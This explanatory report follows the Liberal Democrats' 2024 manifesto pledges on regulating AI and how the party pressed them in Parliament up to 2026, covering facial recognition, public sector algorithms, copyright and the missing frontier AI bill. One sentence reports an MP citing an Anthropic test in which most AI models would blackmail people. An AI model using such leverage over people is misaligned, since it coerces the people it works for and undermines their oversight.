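# The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto pledges on regulating AI

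## What the party promised on AI in June 2024

The Liberal Democrats, Britain's main centrist party, fought the general election of 4 July 2024 on the manifesto *For a Fair Deal* (2024). Their leader, Ed Davey, launched it on 10 June, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact published its check of the manifesto's claims, *Liberal Democrat 2024 manifesto* (2024), the same day. Most of the manifesto concerns health, social care, sewage and relations with Europe. Eight of its promises, spread across four chapters, concern artificial intelligence or the surveillance that AI makes possible.

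Labour won the election with 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The Conservatives, in office since 2010, fell to 121. The Liberal Democrats rose from 11 seats in 2019 to 72 and became the third-largest party, whose leader gets two questions to the prime minister every week. Before the vote, the party had far fewer MPs than the Scottish National Party and so, as Kavanagh (2024) noted in *Manifesto Analysis 2024*, got fewer questions. In opposition, the Liberal Democrats could not enact their manifesto, but they could press a government that had made its own promise on AI.

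Britain had no general law on AI in 2024. The Conservative government had set out its approach in a white paper in March 2023. Existing regulators would each regulate AI in their own field, guided by shared principles of safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The Information Commissioner would cover personal data, for instance, and the Financial Conduct Authority would cover banks. Ministers gave these bodies no new powers and named no lead regulator. They confirmed the approach in February 2024, but conceded that AI would eventually need "legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". Lord Young, a Conservative peer, read that passage out in the House of Lords a month later, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record.

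Rishi Sunak's government relied on voluntary cooperation from developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and founded an institute to test new models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had no legal power to make developers cooperate.

### The pledges, chapter by chapter

The central promise is in chapter 4, on business and jobs. A Liberal Democrat government would create a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework for artificial intelligence", in the words of the Scottish Liberal Democrats' *Scottish Manifesto*, the party's edition for Scotland, which has the same AI pledges as the UK-wide text. A cross-sectoral framework is one set of AI rules for the whole economy, in place of separate rules from each industry's regulator. The party gave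 it three aims:

- to promote innovation "while creating certainty for AI users, developers and investors";
- to establish "transparency and accountability for AI systems in the public sector";
- to make the use of personal data and AI "unbiased, transparent and accurate", with respect for "the privacy of innocent people".

The party's accountability pledge covered only the public sector, so a bank or recruiter using AI would have faced nothing more definite than the rule about bias and accuracy. The phrase "innocent people" comes from arguments about policing and is odd in a chapter for employers.

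In the same chapter, the party promised to negotiate British entry to the Trade and Technology Council, a forum that the United States and the European Union set up in 2021 to coordinate their policies on technology and trade. It also promised to agree with other countries "common standards for AI risk and impact assessment, testing, monitoring and audit". Common standards are meant to let a developer test and document a system once and sell it in several markets, even where the laws differ.

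The Council was a weak means of achieving this. Both of its members would have had to agree to admit Britain, and it could not make law for either. Its ministers met for the sixth time in Leuven in April 2024, their last meeting before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. The Council then fell dormant, so within about seven months of the manifesto's launch there was no active body for Britain to join. The aim of common standards did not depend on the Council and still stands.

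The most concrete of the eight pledges, in Chapter 19 on rights and equality, is to immediately halt the use of live facial recognition by police and private companies. This software scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a list of wanted people in real time. The party gave a reason in a passage on race equality, where it called the technology "most likely to wrongly identify black people and women". That passage omits the word "live", which leaves some doubt about whether the party also meant to stop police from searching stored footage.

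Alongside the halt, the party promised "a legally binding regulatory framework for all forms of biometric surveillance", which means identifying or tracking people by bodily features. No British statute dealt specifically with police use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police used it unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. The ruling rested on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which the party promised to uphold in the same list of pledges. Open Rights Group's *General Election 2024 manifesto analysis* (2024) reports that Labour would also keep the Convention, while the Conservatives were ready to leave it if it obstructed immigration policy. The manifesto does not explain how the halt and the framework fit together. A framework implies that some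 uses would be lawful, so the halt may have been a pause until Parliament had legislated, or permanent for live systems.

The third promise in the chapter was a Digital Bill of Rights, covering privacy, free expression and taking part online without harassment. The pledge does not mention AI or automated decision-making (decisions about people made wholly or partly by software), though a right to privacy would affect both.

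In chapter 20, on political reform, the party promised national and local citizens' assemblies on large public questions such as the climate emergency and "the use of artificial intelligence and algorithms by the state". A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations, which governments can ignore. In chapter 21, on defence, the party promised to support treaties on "the principles and limits of the use of technology in modern warfare". Autonomous weapons would be the obvious subject, although the party did not name them.

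Every chapter of the manifesto opens with a short list of priorities, followed by a longer list of further measures. Only one of the eight promises on AI, the halt to live facial recognition, is in an opening list. The framework for AI is well down the longer list in its chapter, between finance for growing companies and trade policy.

### What the text leaves out

The party did not say who would enforce the framework, what powers the enforcer would have, what penalties a company or a ministry would face, or when a bill would come. It promised that the framework would be "well-resourced" but gave no funding figure. The same chapter was more specific about employment rights, promising a Worker Protection Enforcement Authority that would take over duties then split between three agencies. It would be much easier to check whether a government had set up that authority than to judge whether a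 given law amounted to a "clear, workable" framework for AI.

The Liberal Democrats' "cross-sectoral" framework could have meant a single AI regulator, or legal duties common to the whole economy and enforced by the existing regulators. The second would have been a much smaller change from the policy of the Conservatives, who also described their principles as cross-sectoral but left each regulator to apply them as it saw fit. Unlike those principles, the duties would have had the force of law, and they would have covered activities, such as recruitment, that no existing regulator clearly supervises.

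The manifesto contains no rules for frontier models. Its AI passage mentions developers once, as people who deserve certainty. The nearest thing to a safety measure is the line on common standards for testing and audit, but the party did not say whether any developer would have to meet them. The AI passage also leaves out copyright. In its chapter on culture, the party backed "modern and flexible" rules on patents, copyright and licensing, wording that could suit AI companies better than the writers and musicians whose work they were using as training data.

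UKTN (2024), a technology news site, reported the framework but said the party had not laid out its specifics. That criticism bears on everything the party did afterwards. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) found that plans to exploit and regulate AI featured prominently. AI does appear in many places in the manifesto, but not in the foreword or the summary of the party's five themes. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought Labour had highlighted the digital agenda more than either the Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats had.

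### Labour's promise, and two test cases

Labour published its own manifesto three days later, on 13 June. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. This was no more detailed than the Liberal Democrat version, with no regulator, no powers and no penalties either. But it was clear about who would have to obey, and that the duty would be a legal one. (Labour had still not introduced the bill by December 2026.)

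The parties differed more on surveillance. Ropes & Gray's *UK General Election 2024 Party Manifesto Comparison* (2024) contrasts the Liberal Democrats' proposed halt to facial recognition with a Conservative promise to give police new powers and tools, including facial recognition, and lists nothing from Labour on the subject. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Greens wanted to regulate AI on a precautionary basis. The firm worried that rules based only on risk could stifle the technology.

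Two invented cases show how differently the Labour and Liberal Democrat pledges on AI would have worked.

In the first example, a benefits agency buys software that scores every claim for the risk of fraud. Claims with high scores go to an investigator, and payment stops in the meantime. A claimant waits six weeks for money without knowing why. The Liberal Democrat framework would have covered the scoring tool as a public sector AI system, so the agency would have had to be open about it and accountable for it. Because the tool uses personal data, it would also have had to be unbiased and accurate. A citizens' assembly might have debated whether the state should score claimants at all. The party did not say to whom the agency would be accountable or what remedy would be available, so it is unclear whether the claimant could have got the decision reversed. Labour's promise would not have helped,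 because the agency does not develop powerful models and a scoring tool is usually a fairly simple statistical program.

In the second case, a company finishes training a new frontier model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help an amateur break into computer networks. Labour's pledge was aimed at companies like this one, although Labour had not said whether the law would require outside testing, a report to the government or a delay in release. The Liberal Democrat pledges barely covered this case. The rule about privacy and accuracy might have applied if the company had trained the model on personal data, and testing standards would have applied if Britain had agreed them with other countries and made them compulsory. Neither the rule nor the standards would have given a minister or regulator clear authority to intervene before release.

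A government could have kept both the Liberal Democrat and Labour promises. Suppose an agency's supplier builds a tool for scoring claimants on top of a frontier model, and the tool gives lower scores to people with foreign names. The Liberal Democrat rules would have bound the agency, while Labour's would have bound the model's developer. A party that wanted to regulate everyone involved would have needed something like the two together.

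### Where the pledges came from

Several of the eight pledges were old. The party had promised a digital bill of rights nine years earlier under Nick Clegg, as Silicon UK reported in *Pro-Privacy Lib Dem Manifesto Details Digital Bill Of Rights And Green Economy* (2015). The business chapter's introduction sets out an ambition to lead the world in "ethical, inclusive new technology, including artificial intelligence", which appears almost unchanged in the 2019 manifesto, as quoted by Computer Weekly. The demand that AI be unbiased, transparent and accurate also dates from 2019, when the party wanted to include it in a "Lovelace Code of Ethics".

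The pledge to halt live facial recognition has a clear source outside the party. The campaign group Big Brother Watch gathered signatures for a joint statement asking police and private companies to stop using the technology at once (*65 parliamentarians call for "immediate stop" to live facial recognition surveillance*). The Guardian's *MPs and peers call for immediate stop to live facial recognition surveillance* (2023) dates the call to 6 October 2023. Davey signed, as did the former Conservative minister David Davis and the Green MP Caroline Lucas, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Some signatories thought the technology incompatible with human rights, while others objected that it had no legal basis or that Parliament had never voted on it. These differences may be why the manifesto promises both an outright halt and legislation.

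The framework for AI was new. In autumn 2023 the party had issued a shorter draft of its programme, also titled *For a Fair Deal*. The draft's business chapter includes the line about ethical and inclusive technology but not the framework. The party added the framework in the following months, and the most likely influence is a House of Lords debate on 22 March 2024.

The debate was on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill of Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister, and such bills rarely become law without government support. Holmes proposed many of the measures that the manifesto would lack. His bill would create a small AI authority to look for gaps between all the existing regulators, and would put the principles from the government's white paper into law. Any organisation using AI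 would have to appoint an AI responsible officer. Companies would have to label products that contained AI and report the copyrighted material they had used, and ministers could create offences and fines. To explain why gaps mattered, Holmes asked where people should turn if an AI system had wrongly kept them off a shortlist for a job. Lord Young made a similar point about schools, where AI was marking homework and tutoring children and it was hard to say which of several public bodies was in charge.

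Lord Ranger, another Conservative, liked the ambition but did not believe a single authority could manage the technology, and thought it would need vast resources to try. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, backed the bill because it was simple, and warned that innovators would be put off by a regulator on the scale of those for finance and pensions. The Liberal Democrats' manifesto contains no answer to these serious objections to a cross-sectoral regulator.

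Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats, wished Holmes's bill "very well" and called it "a really good start". He went further than the bill, calling for cross-sectoral regulation according to risk, with extra rules for fields such as financial services, that would bind both the developers of AI and the organisations that adopt it. Parts of his speech closely resemble the manifesto. According to Hansard, he said that business needs "clarity, certainty and consistency", and that countries with differing laws should agree common standards of "risk and impact assessment, testing, audit". The manifesto, published eleven weeks later, promised certainty for developers and common standards for "risk and impact assessment, testing, monitoring and audit". Clement-Jones, or someone working from that speech, probably supplied the wording. The manifesto left out most of the speech's detail: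 redress for people harmed by AI, labels on AI-generated material, protection for artists and performers, and any mention of an AI authority. The Lords passed Holmes's bill in May, but it lapsed when Parliament broke up for the election.

One reason for the missing detail is that the party had not yet decided its policy. That spring, a working group under Jonathan Everett consulted members through the Liberal Democrats' *Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), known as Consultation Paper 155, which states that it "does not represent agreed Party policy". The group asked what the aim of regulating AI should be, and whether Britain should have a single AI regulator or make AI part of every regulator's job. It also asked whether the rules should govern how developers build a system, including its data and algorithms, or only what people use it for. The group thought Britain's ability to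 regulate the development of AI was "quite limited" because most of the big technology companies were based abroad. That view would help explain why the manifesto contained a good deal about the state's own use of AI and some hopes for international standards, but nothing that would bind a frontier developer in California.

Members had until 5 April to reply. The working group was due to give the party's policy committee a draft by June and bring a finished paper to the autumn conference. A longer *Science, Innovation and Technology* followed, with half of its contents on AI. But Sunak called the election on 22 May, and the party published its manifesto before the conference could choose between one regulator and many.

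## Attempts to write the pledges into law, July 2024 to June 2025

King Charles opened the new Parliament on 17 July 2024 with a King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the session. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 bills. None was an AI bill, although Euronews (2024) reported that many people had predicted one. Ministers would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In the published text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), promises are often followed by the name of a bill in brackets. "Employment Rights Bill" appears this way just before the sentence on AI, which has no bill name after it.

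Lord Clement-Jones replied for the Liberal Democrats on 22 July. He had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018 and now spoke for the party in the Lords on science and technology. His declared interests included advising the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy and chairing the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects copyright fees for writers. The society's members stood to gain from the copyright rules he later supported, though the party's MPs argued for the same rules.

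His speech is in *King's Speech (4th Day) Debate*, republished from Hansard by the website Parallel Parliament. He hoped the missing bill was "a mere timing issue" and asked what the government intended. He wanted high-risk AI systems to have to meet international ethical and safety standards. This was firmer than the manifesto, in which the party hoped to agree common standards with other countries. He wanted public bodies to be open about their use of algorithms and to offer redress. He also said AI companies needed licences to train their models on copyright material. Neither redress nor copyright was in the manifesto's AI pledges. He did not ask for the cross-sectoral framework by name.

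### A bill on public sector algorithms

On 9 September 2024 Clement-Jones introduced the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* in the UK Parliament. This private member's bill would regulate software that makes or supports decisions in the public sector. It closely matches the manifesto's pledge on AI in the public sector and supplies most of the detail missing from the pledge.

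Clause 2 covers any system, tool or statistical model that a public authority uses to "inform, recommend or make" a decision about the people it serves. This would include a system that scores benefit claims for fraud risk, even if a human investigator makes the final decision. The clause exempts national security and software that only does calculations an official could do by hand. The bill would have applied in England and Wales.

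Under clause 3, the agency would have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it used the scoring tool. The assessment would describe the tool, weigh its benefits against its risks, test it for bias and include outside scrutiny of its accuracy. The agency would have 30 days to publish the result, and would have to update it whenever the tool's functions or scope changed. Clause 4 would also require the agency to complete a public Algorithmic Transparency Record before using or buying the tool. The record would explain why the agency wants the tool, how it works, how it feeds into decisions and which humans oversee it.

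Clause 5 would require the agency to state on a public register that software played a part in its decisions, and to ensure that each person affected gets a "meaningful and personalised explanation". The agency would also have to audit the tool regularly. Under clause 6, the officials who take the final decision would need training and the authority to challenge the software. Clause 7 would require logs, normally kept for five years, so that an auditor could check whether officials followed the software's recommendations.

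Clause 8 bans systems that a public body cannot properly examine, including when the supplier's contract or intellectual property prevents it. Under the bill, public bodies should also make suppliers disclose their test results, including those for any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) inside the product, and submit the system to the AI Safety Institute on request. This is the closest the bill comes to regulating frontier AI, and it would have affected a developer only if the state wanted to buy a product containing its model.

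Clause 9 would require ministers to ensure that an independent dispute resolution service was available, where people could challenge a decision or get redress. This improved on the manifesto, but the clause does not define the service's powers. The bill also has no penalty for a public body that ignores it.

Clement-Jones had been working on these ideas for years. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill 2021-22* describes an earlier bill of his that also required impact assessments and would have created a minister for standards in algorithm use. In March 2024, before the manifesto, JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024), two legal charities, backed similar amendments he had proposed to the Conservatives' data bill. He told peers that the new bill followed a Canadian government directive. Although the bill carried out a manifesto pledge, he would very likely have introduced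 it anyway.

The Lords debated the bill on 13 December 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024). Clement-Jones took much of his evidence from Big Brother Watch, which had found councils secretly giving fraud risk scores to some 540,000 benefits applicants. It had also found that a government algorithm wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud and error. Public bodies already had a standard form for publishing details of such tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but by Clement-Jones's count they had published only nine records since 2022.

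Lord Knight, a Labour peer, asked why the bill applied only to public authorities when private employers were using software to hire, manage and fire people. Clement-Jones answered that the government already had reservations about a limited bill and would have more about a broad one. That was realistic, but the limited scope meant his bill covered only one part of the cross-sectoral framework his party had promised.

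Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, agreed with the bill's aims but thought its definition of an algorithm far too broad. He also objected that public bodies could not reassess a system at every update, because systems often change daily. His objection overstates what clause 3 requires, since a routine update need not alter a system's functions or scope. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired a design panel for the government's new digital centre, sympathised with the bill but understood that Canada had found its own rules heavy and resource-intensive to carry out. Clement-Jones called the Canadian directive "perfectly practical".

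The minister, Baroness Jones, expressed "reservations" about the bill. The recording standard was now mandatory for government departments, and she preferred to keep it as a policy because officials could test and revise a policy more easily than a statute. She said data protection law already gave people the right to learn of an automated decision, challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. She therefore saw no need for legislation "at this time". But those rights applied only to decisions made solely by software. Unlike the bill, they would not have helped a claimant whose score went to an investigator with real discretion.

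When the Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025, Lord Leong said for the government that departments had published 24 more records since December. Clement-Jones said the standard still lacked impact assessments and any requirement for human oversight. The bill went to the Commons, where MPs never debated it, and it lapsed when the session ended in 2026.

### The action plan and automated decisions

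The party's MPs had a chance to raise AI regulation on 13 January 2025, when Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Commons. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written the plan for the government to expand the AI industry and the use of AI in public services. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, replied that "safety and AI innovation must go hand in hand". According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), she asked how ministers would safeguard public data in a planned national data library, who would get training, and how small companies and all parts of the country would benefit. She also urged Kyle to reconsider his plans on copyright. She did not ask for a cross-sectoral framework or the frontier AI bill. Kyle promised to have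 "safety assured from the outset", but did not mention a law.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a better opportunity because it was a government bill and so almost certain to pass, and any amendment that survived would become law with it. It also changed the rules on automated decision-making. The existing law, Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, normally barred organisations from leaving significant decisions about people entirely to software. The bill kept that restriction for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or race. It allowed other decisions to be fully automated, provided that people could find out about the decision, contest it and have a human review it.

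Clement-Jones thought this clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill". His amendments came up on 21 January 2025 at report stage, when the whole House can vote on changes (the debate is in Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025)). He proposed to:

- extend the safeguards to decisions made "predominantly" by software;
- make the government define "meaningful human involvement", the test of whether a decision counts as automated, or explain within six months why it need not;
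- require public bodies to publish details of the systems they used, as in his own bill.

He also moved to delete the whole clause, though his purpose was to draw out a promise from the minister.

Lord Vallance, for the government, replied that a "predominantly" automated decision already had meaningful human involvement. Applying the safeguards to such decisions, he said, would leave organisations unsure when they had to comply and might discourage them from adopting useful systems. He did not want a fixed definition of human involvement because what counted depended on context. Under the Information Commissioner's existing guidance, a reviewer had to actively consider a decision and be free to change it. He did promise to require the Commissioner to write a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, and to involve peers in the work. Clement-Jones put none of his amendments to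 a vote.

The promised code was the most useful thing the party got from the debate. It would cover companies as well as the state, although only where they used personal data. But it was a minister's promise to make regulations later, and the bill itself did not require it. (The government did write one of Clement-Jones's other ideas into the bill, letting charities email past supporters without asking for fresh consent.)

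In the same debate, Camrose proposed that AI used in automated decisions should have due regard to the five principles in the Conservatives' 2023 white paper, which his own party had chosen not to make law when in office. He argued that until there was an AI bill, the clause might be "the entirety of our AI-specific laws". Clement-Jones supported the principles and wanted them at the front of a future AI bill, but he doubted that they belonged in this bill, where they might overlap with data protection law and produce "a very confused regulator". The amendment lost by 112 votes to 79. Clement-Jones's drafting objection was reasonable, but as the Liberal Democrats' spokesman he was arguing against a small step towards the common rules for AI that his party had promised, in the hope of a bill that ministers had not introduced.

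Collins took up automated decisions again in the Commons on 7 May 2025. Her amendments would have required the human reviewer to be competent and able to change the outcome, added protection for children, and given people explanations in plain language. They did not become part of the bill.

### Copyright and the training of AI

The longest fight over the data bill was about copyright and had little to do with the manifesto. AI companies train their models on very large collections of text, images and music, much of it copied from the web by programs called crawlers. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Ministers called this their preferred option.

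Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led the opposition. She introduced her amendments, which Clement-Jones co-signed, on 28 January 2025. She explained in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025) that operators of crawlers marketed in Britain would have to obey British copyright law and reveal who they were and what they had taken. The Information Commissioner could enforce the rules, and copyright owners could sue. Kidron insisted that the existing law was clear, but that creators could not enforce it without knowing who had copied their work. Her economic argument was less convincing, because she compared the £126 billion that the creative industries contribute each year with a forecast gain of £47 billion a year from AI, as if Britain would have to give up all of the first to get the second.

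Kidron won by 145 votes to 126. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) lists 54 Liberal Democrats among her supporters, more than from any other group, along with 49 crossbenchers, who belong to no party, and 22 Conservatives. Without the Liberal Democrats' votes, she would have lost by 91 votes to 126. Kidron led the campaign, and the Liberal Democrats also supplied one of the signatures.

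Labour had a large majority in the Commons and removed Kidron's clauses in committee. On 7 May Collins proposed a new clause 2, which revived the first of them. The clause, printed in TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025), would have given ministers six months to draft regulations making the operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models comply with British copyright law, wherever they trained the models. An American company with British users could not have avoided the rules by copying the works in California. The clause would have bound the developers of frontier models, which nothing in the manifesto clearly did, but it covered only copyright, not whether a model was dangerous.

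David Davis, a Conservative who shared Collins's aim, asked her what she would do if AI companies threatened to withhold their products from Britain. She answered that they were "not going anywhere" because Britain had a thriving technology sector, and that money, skills and infrastructure mattered more to them (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025). She offered no evidence about the large American developers, the companies most likely to make such a threat.

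Chris Bryant, speaking for the government, said that it had not decided what to do and wanted more licensing. He argued that the EU's rules, which had the same aim, had failed to encourage it. He offered new duties for ministers instead of AI companies. Ministers would have to assess the economic impact of the options and report on matters such as technical ways for owners to control the use of their work. MPs agreed to the economic assessment without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025).

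Collins's clause lost by 88 votes to 287, according to the Liberal Democrats' press release *Lib Dems slam Govt as "asleep at the wheel" on tech* (2025), though TheyWorkForYou has 286 against. All 54 Liberal Democrats who voted supported the clause, and all 284 Labour MPs who voted opposed it. The press release says that Conservative MPs abstained, and most did, but six voted with Collins, including the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith. The other Liberal Democrat proposal put to a vote that evening would have raised from 13 to 16 the age at which children can consent to social media companies using their data. It lost by 76 votes to 295.

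The bill then passed back and forth between the two Houses. Kidron now concentrated on making AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used, and peers kept adding versions of this requirement to the bill. MPs removed the first by 297 votes to 168 on 14 May (Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM*, 2025). They rejected another by 195 to 124 on 22 May (Beyond the Vote, 2025). UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* gives the formal reason for that rejection, which was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds", a matter on which the Commons has the final say. Kidron's next version asked ministers for a statement and a draft bill on copyright and AI, and MPs rejected it by 317 to 185 on 3 June (Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F*, 2025).

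By this point ministers were promising to keep copyright law as it was and to uphold it. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, another crossbencher, asked on 4 June how anyone could enforce that law if they could not see the copying. But he also said that nobody wished to defeat the whole bill, and that Kidron had called this her last stand, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025). The peers gave way the following week.

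The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. It relaxes the rules on automated decisions much as the government had proposed, and lets ministers define meaningful human involvement in later regulations. It also criminalises creating sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent, as Labour had promised in its manifesto. The Act gives AI companies no new duties on copyright, but the government had to publish a progress statement after six months and its economic assessment and report within nine, three months sooner than it had first offered.

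## Questions about the missing AI bill, June 2025 to May 2026

### How ministers put off the bill

While peers argued over copyright, ministers put off the frontier AI bill. Peter Kyle had promised in July 2024 to "shortly launch a consultation" on it, and that November he said he would legislate within the next year. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*, explained that the bill would have turned a voluntary agreement into a legal duty. Under that agreement, made in November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, would let governments test their most capable models before release.

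Lord Holmes, whose own AI bill had lapsed at the election, recalled in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that a draft of the government's bill was supposed to be ready at the end of 2024. No draft appeared. In a written answer on 15 January 2025, the government told MPs that it still intended "to deliver on the manifesto commitment" to binding requirements (UK Parliament, 2025).

Donald Trump returned to the White House five days later. In February three Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had pushed the bill back to the summer at the earliest. The newspaper City AM reported that ministers were wary of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies (*UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*). The law firm Lewis Silkin expected the bill in the summer "if at all" (*UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US*,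 2025).

The sources were anonymous, but the government's public actions that month were consistent with their account. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation". The government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, whether American criticism explained the delay. The government said publicly that it was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course".

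By June 2025 there was another reason for the delay. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that Kyle now wanted a larger bill covering both safety and copyright, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. That meant waiting until about May 2026. But Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and on 3 December she told Onwurah's committee that she was considering measures for particular problems, not "a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

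Labour's manifesto had pledged a narrow law on a handful of companies, but Kendall's department put that aside for a wider bill that Labour had never promised. Kendall had now ruled out the wider bill, apparently without going back to the narrow one.

King Charles opened the next session on 13 May 2026. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) names 27 bills and does not mention AI, so the cautious sentence from 2024 had gone. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the AI bill "conspicuously absent". DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) picks out two bills that involve AI. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let companies test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions, and the Police Reform Bill would cover facial recognition, but neither was aimed at the developers of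 frontier models.

### What the Liberal Democrats asked

Over the year before that speech, Liberal Democrats raised the missing bill or the gap it left at least six times. The first was on 25 June 2025, six days after the data bill became law. An MP asked Chris Bryant, then a technology minister, when he planned to legislate on AI. "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them," he answered, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

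Victoria Collins asked Bryant to support an AI safety agency with its headquarters in Britain, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. She said Trump wanted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, so Britain could not rely on the United States and should lead. She added that the head of Google DeepMind also wanted such an agency. Bryant called this "a fair point" and said the government was considering it, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records.

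Her proposal went further than the party's manifesto, which had proposed only common standards. But the nuclear agency's inspectors depend on agreements with the countries they visit, and most of the leading AI developers are American. If the US government was as hostile to regulation as Collins thought, it was unlikely to let foreign inspectors into those developers' laboratories.

Clement-Jones asked about the bill itself on 21 July. He quoted a speech in which Kyle had described hackers and criminals using AI and called the results "real, tangible harms, happening right now", and asked why the government was not moving faster. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent, but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". He promised that a consultation "will be launched". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also records his answer to the previous question, in which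 he said existing regulators should handle most AI but some aspects "need to be looked at across AI generally". Of the ministers in these exchanges, Vallance came closest to accepting the case for a cross-sectoral framework.

When Kendall took over in September, Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, urged her in *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (PoliticsHome, 2025) to act. Olney had asked the department in writing when it would consult on frontier AI, but received only a general statement with no date. She quoted Kyle in July 2024 and Vallance a year later promising AI legislation in the same words.

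Her proposal was also the most specific of the six. She wanted Parliament to establish the AI Security Institute in law and give it powers to regulate the most advanced systems. As evidence of the danger, she cited a test by Anthropic in which most AI models, including the company's own, would blackmail people. She wrote that "everyone involved knows what needs to be done", but this was not true even of her own party's MPs.

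On 17 November Holmes, a Conservative, asked when the government would publish its consultation and introduce a bill. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, could not confirm the timing of a bill and promised only to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations". Holmes then called for a "cross-sector, cross-economy" law, the demand closest to the Liberal Democrat manifesto that day.

Clement-Jones asked about copyright (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Ministers were to meet peers the next day in a discussion group they had promised during the passage of the data bill. Clement-Jones said the talks would be meaningless if no bill followed in 2026, and suggested that the lack of a bill would show big technology companies' influence on the government. Lloyd thought it was too early to decide on legislation while the talks were still going on.

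Collins had more time on 10 December, in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote on the subject under debate. She spent most of her speech on harms people were already suffering, including fraud, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that gave advice on suicide. She argued that trust was good for business because companies would not spend money on AI they could not rely on. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), she asked when the AI bill would come, repeated her call for an international agency and proposed a digital Bill of Rights.

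Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation", though he said more about chatbots. A week earlier, Kendall had told Onwurah's committee that the Online Safety Act did not cover all chatbots, and that she would legislate to fill the gap if necessary. This was in line with the approach she had described to the committee, of separate measures for particular harms.

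The last of the six came on 26 January 2026, in an exchange about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Clement-Jones read out Labour's manifesto pledge and pointed out that, 18 months after the election, the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill. Lloyd said she would keep peers updated "should and when we bring forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*). Vallance had promised a consultation in July 2025 without giving a date, but Lloyd's answer did not commit the government to holding one.

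### The case for waiting

Ministers argued for regulating AI at the point of use instead of through a general AI law, because the same model can do little harm in one setting and a great deal in another. Narayan said action was "most feasible" at the point of use. Equality law already applies if an employer's software discriminates against applicants, and competition law applies if companies' pricing algorithms collude. Lloyd gave the example of the medicines regulator, which was setting up supervised trials for AI used as a medical device. A new AI authority would have to learn a lot about medicine before it could run such trials equally well.

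Martin Wrigley, the Liberal Democrat MP for Newton Abbot, supported Narayan in the Westminster Hall debate, saying that regulating AI as a technology was like regulating "a wheel rather than regulating the car". He said most of the harms were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, so the rules should concern outcomes. He also pointed out that a model can give different answers to the same question, which defeats tests that compare its output with one expected result. This makes safety tests for models hard to draft, though a regulator checking a finished product would face the same difficulty.

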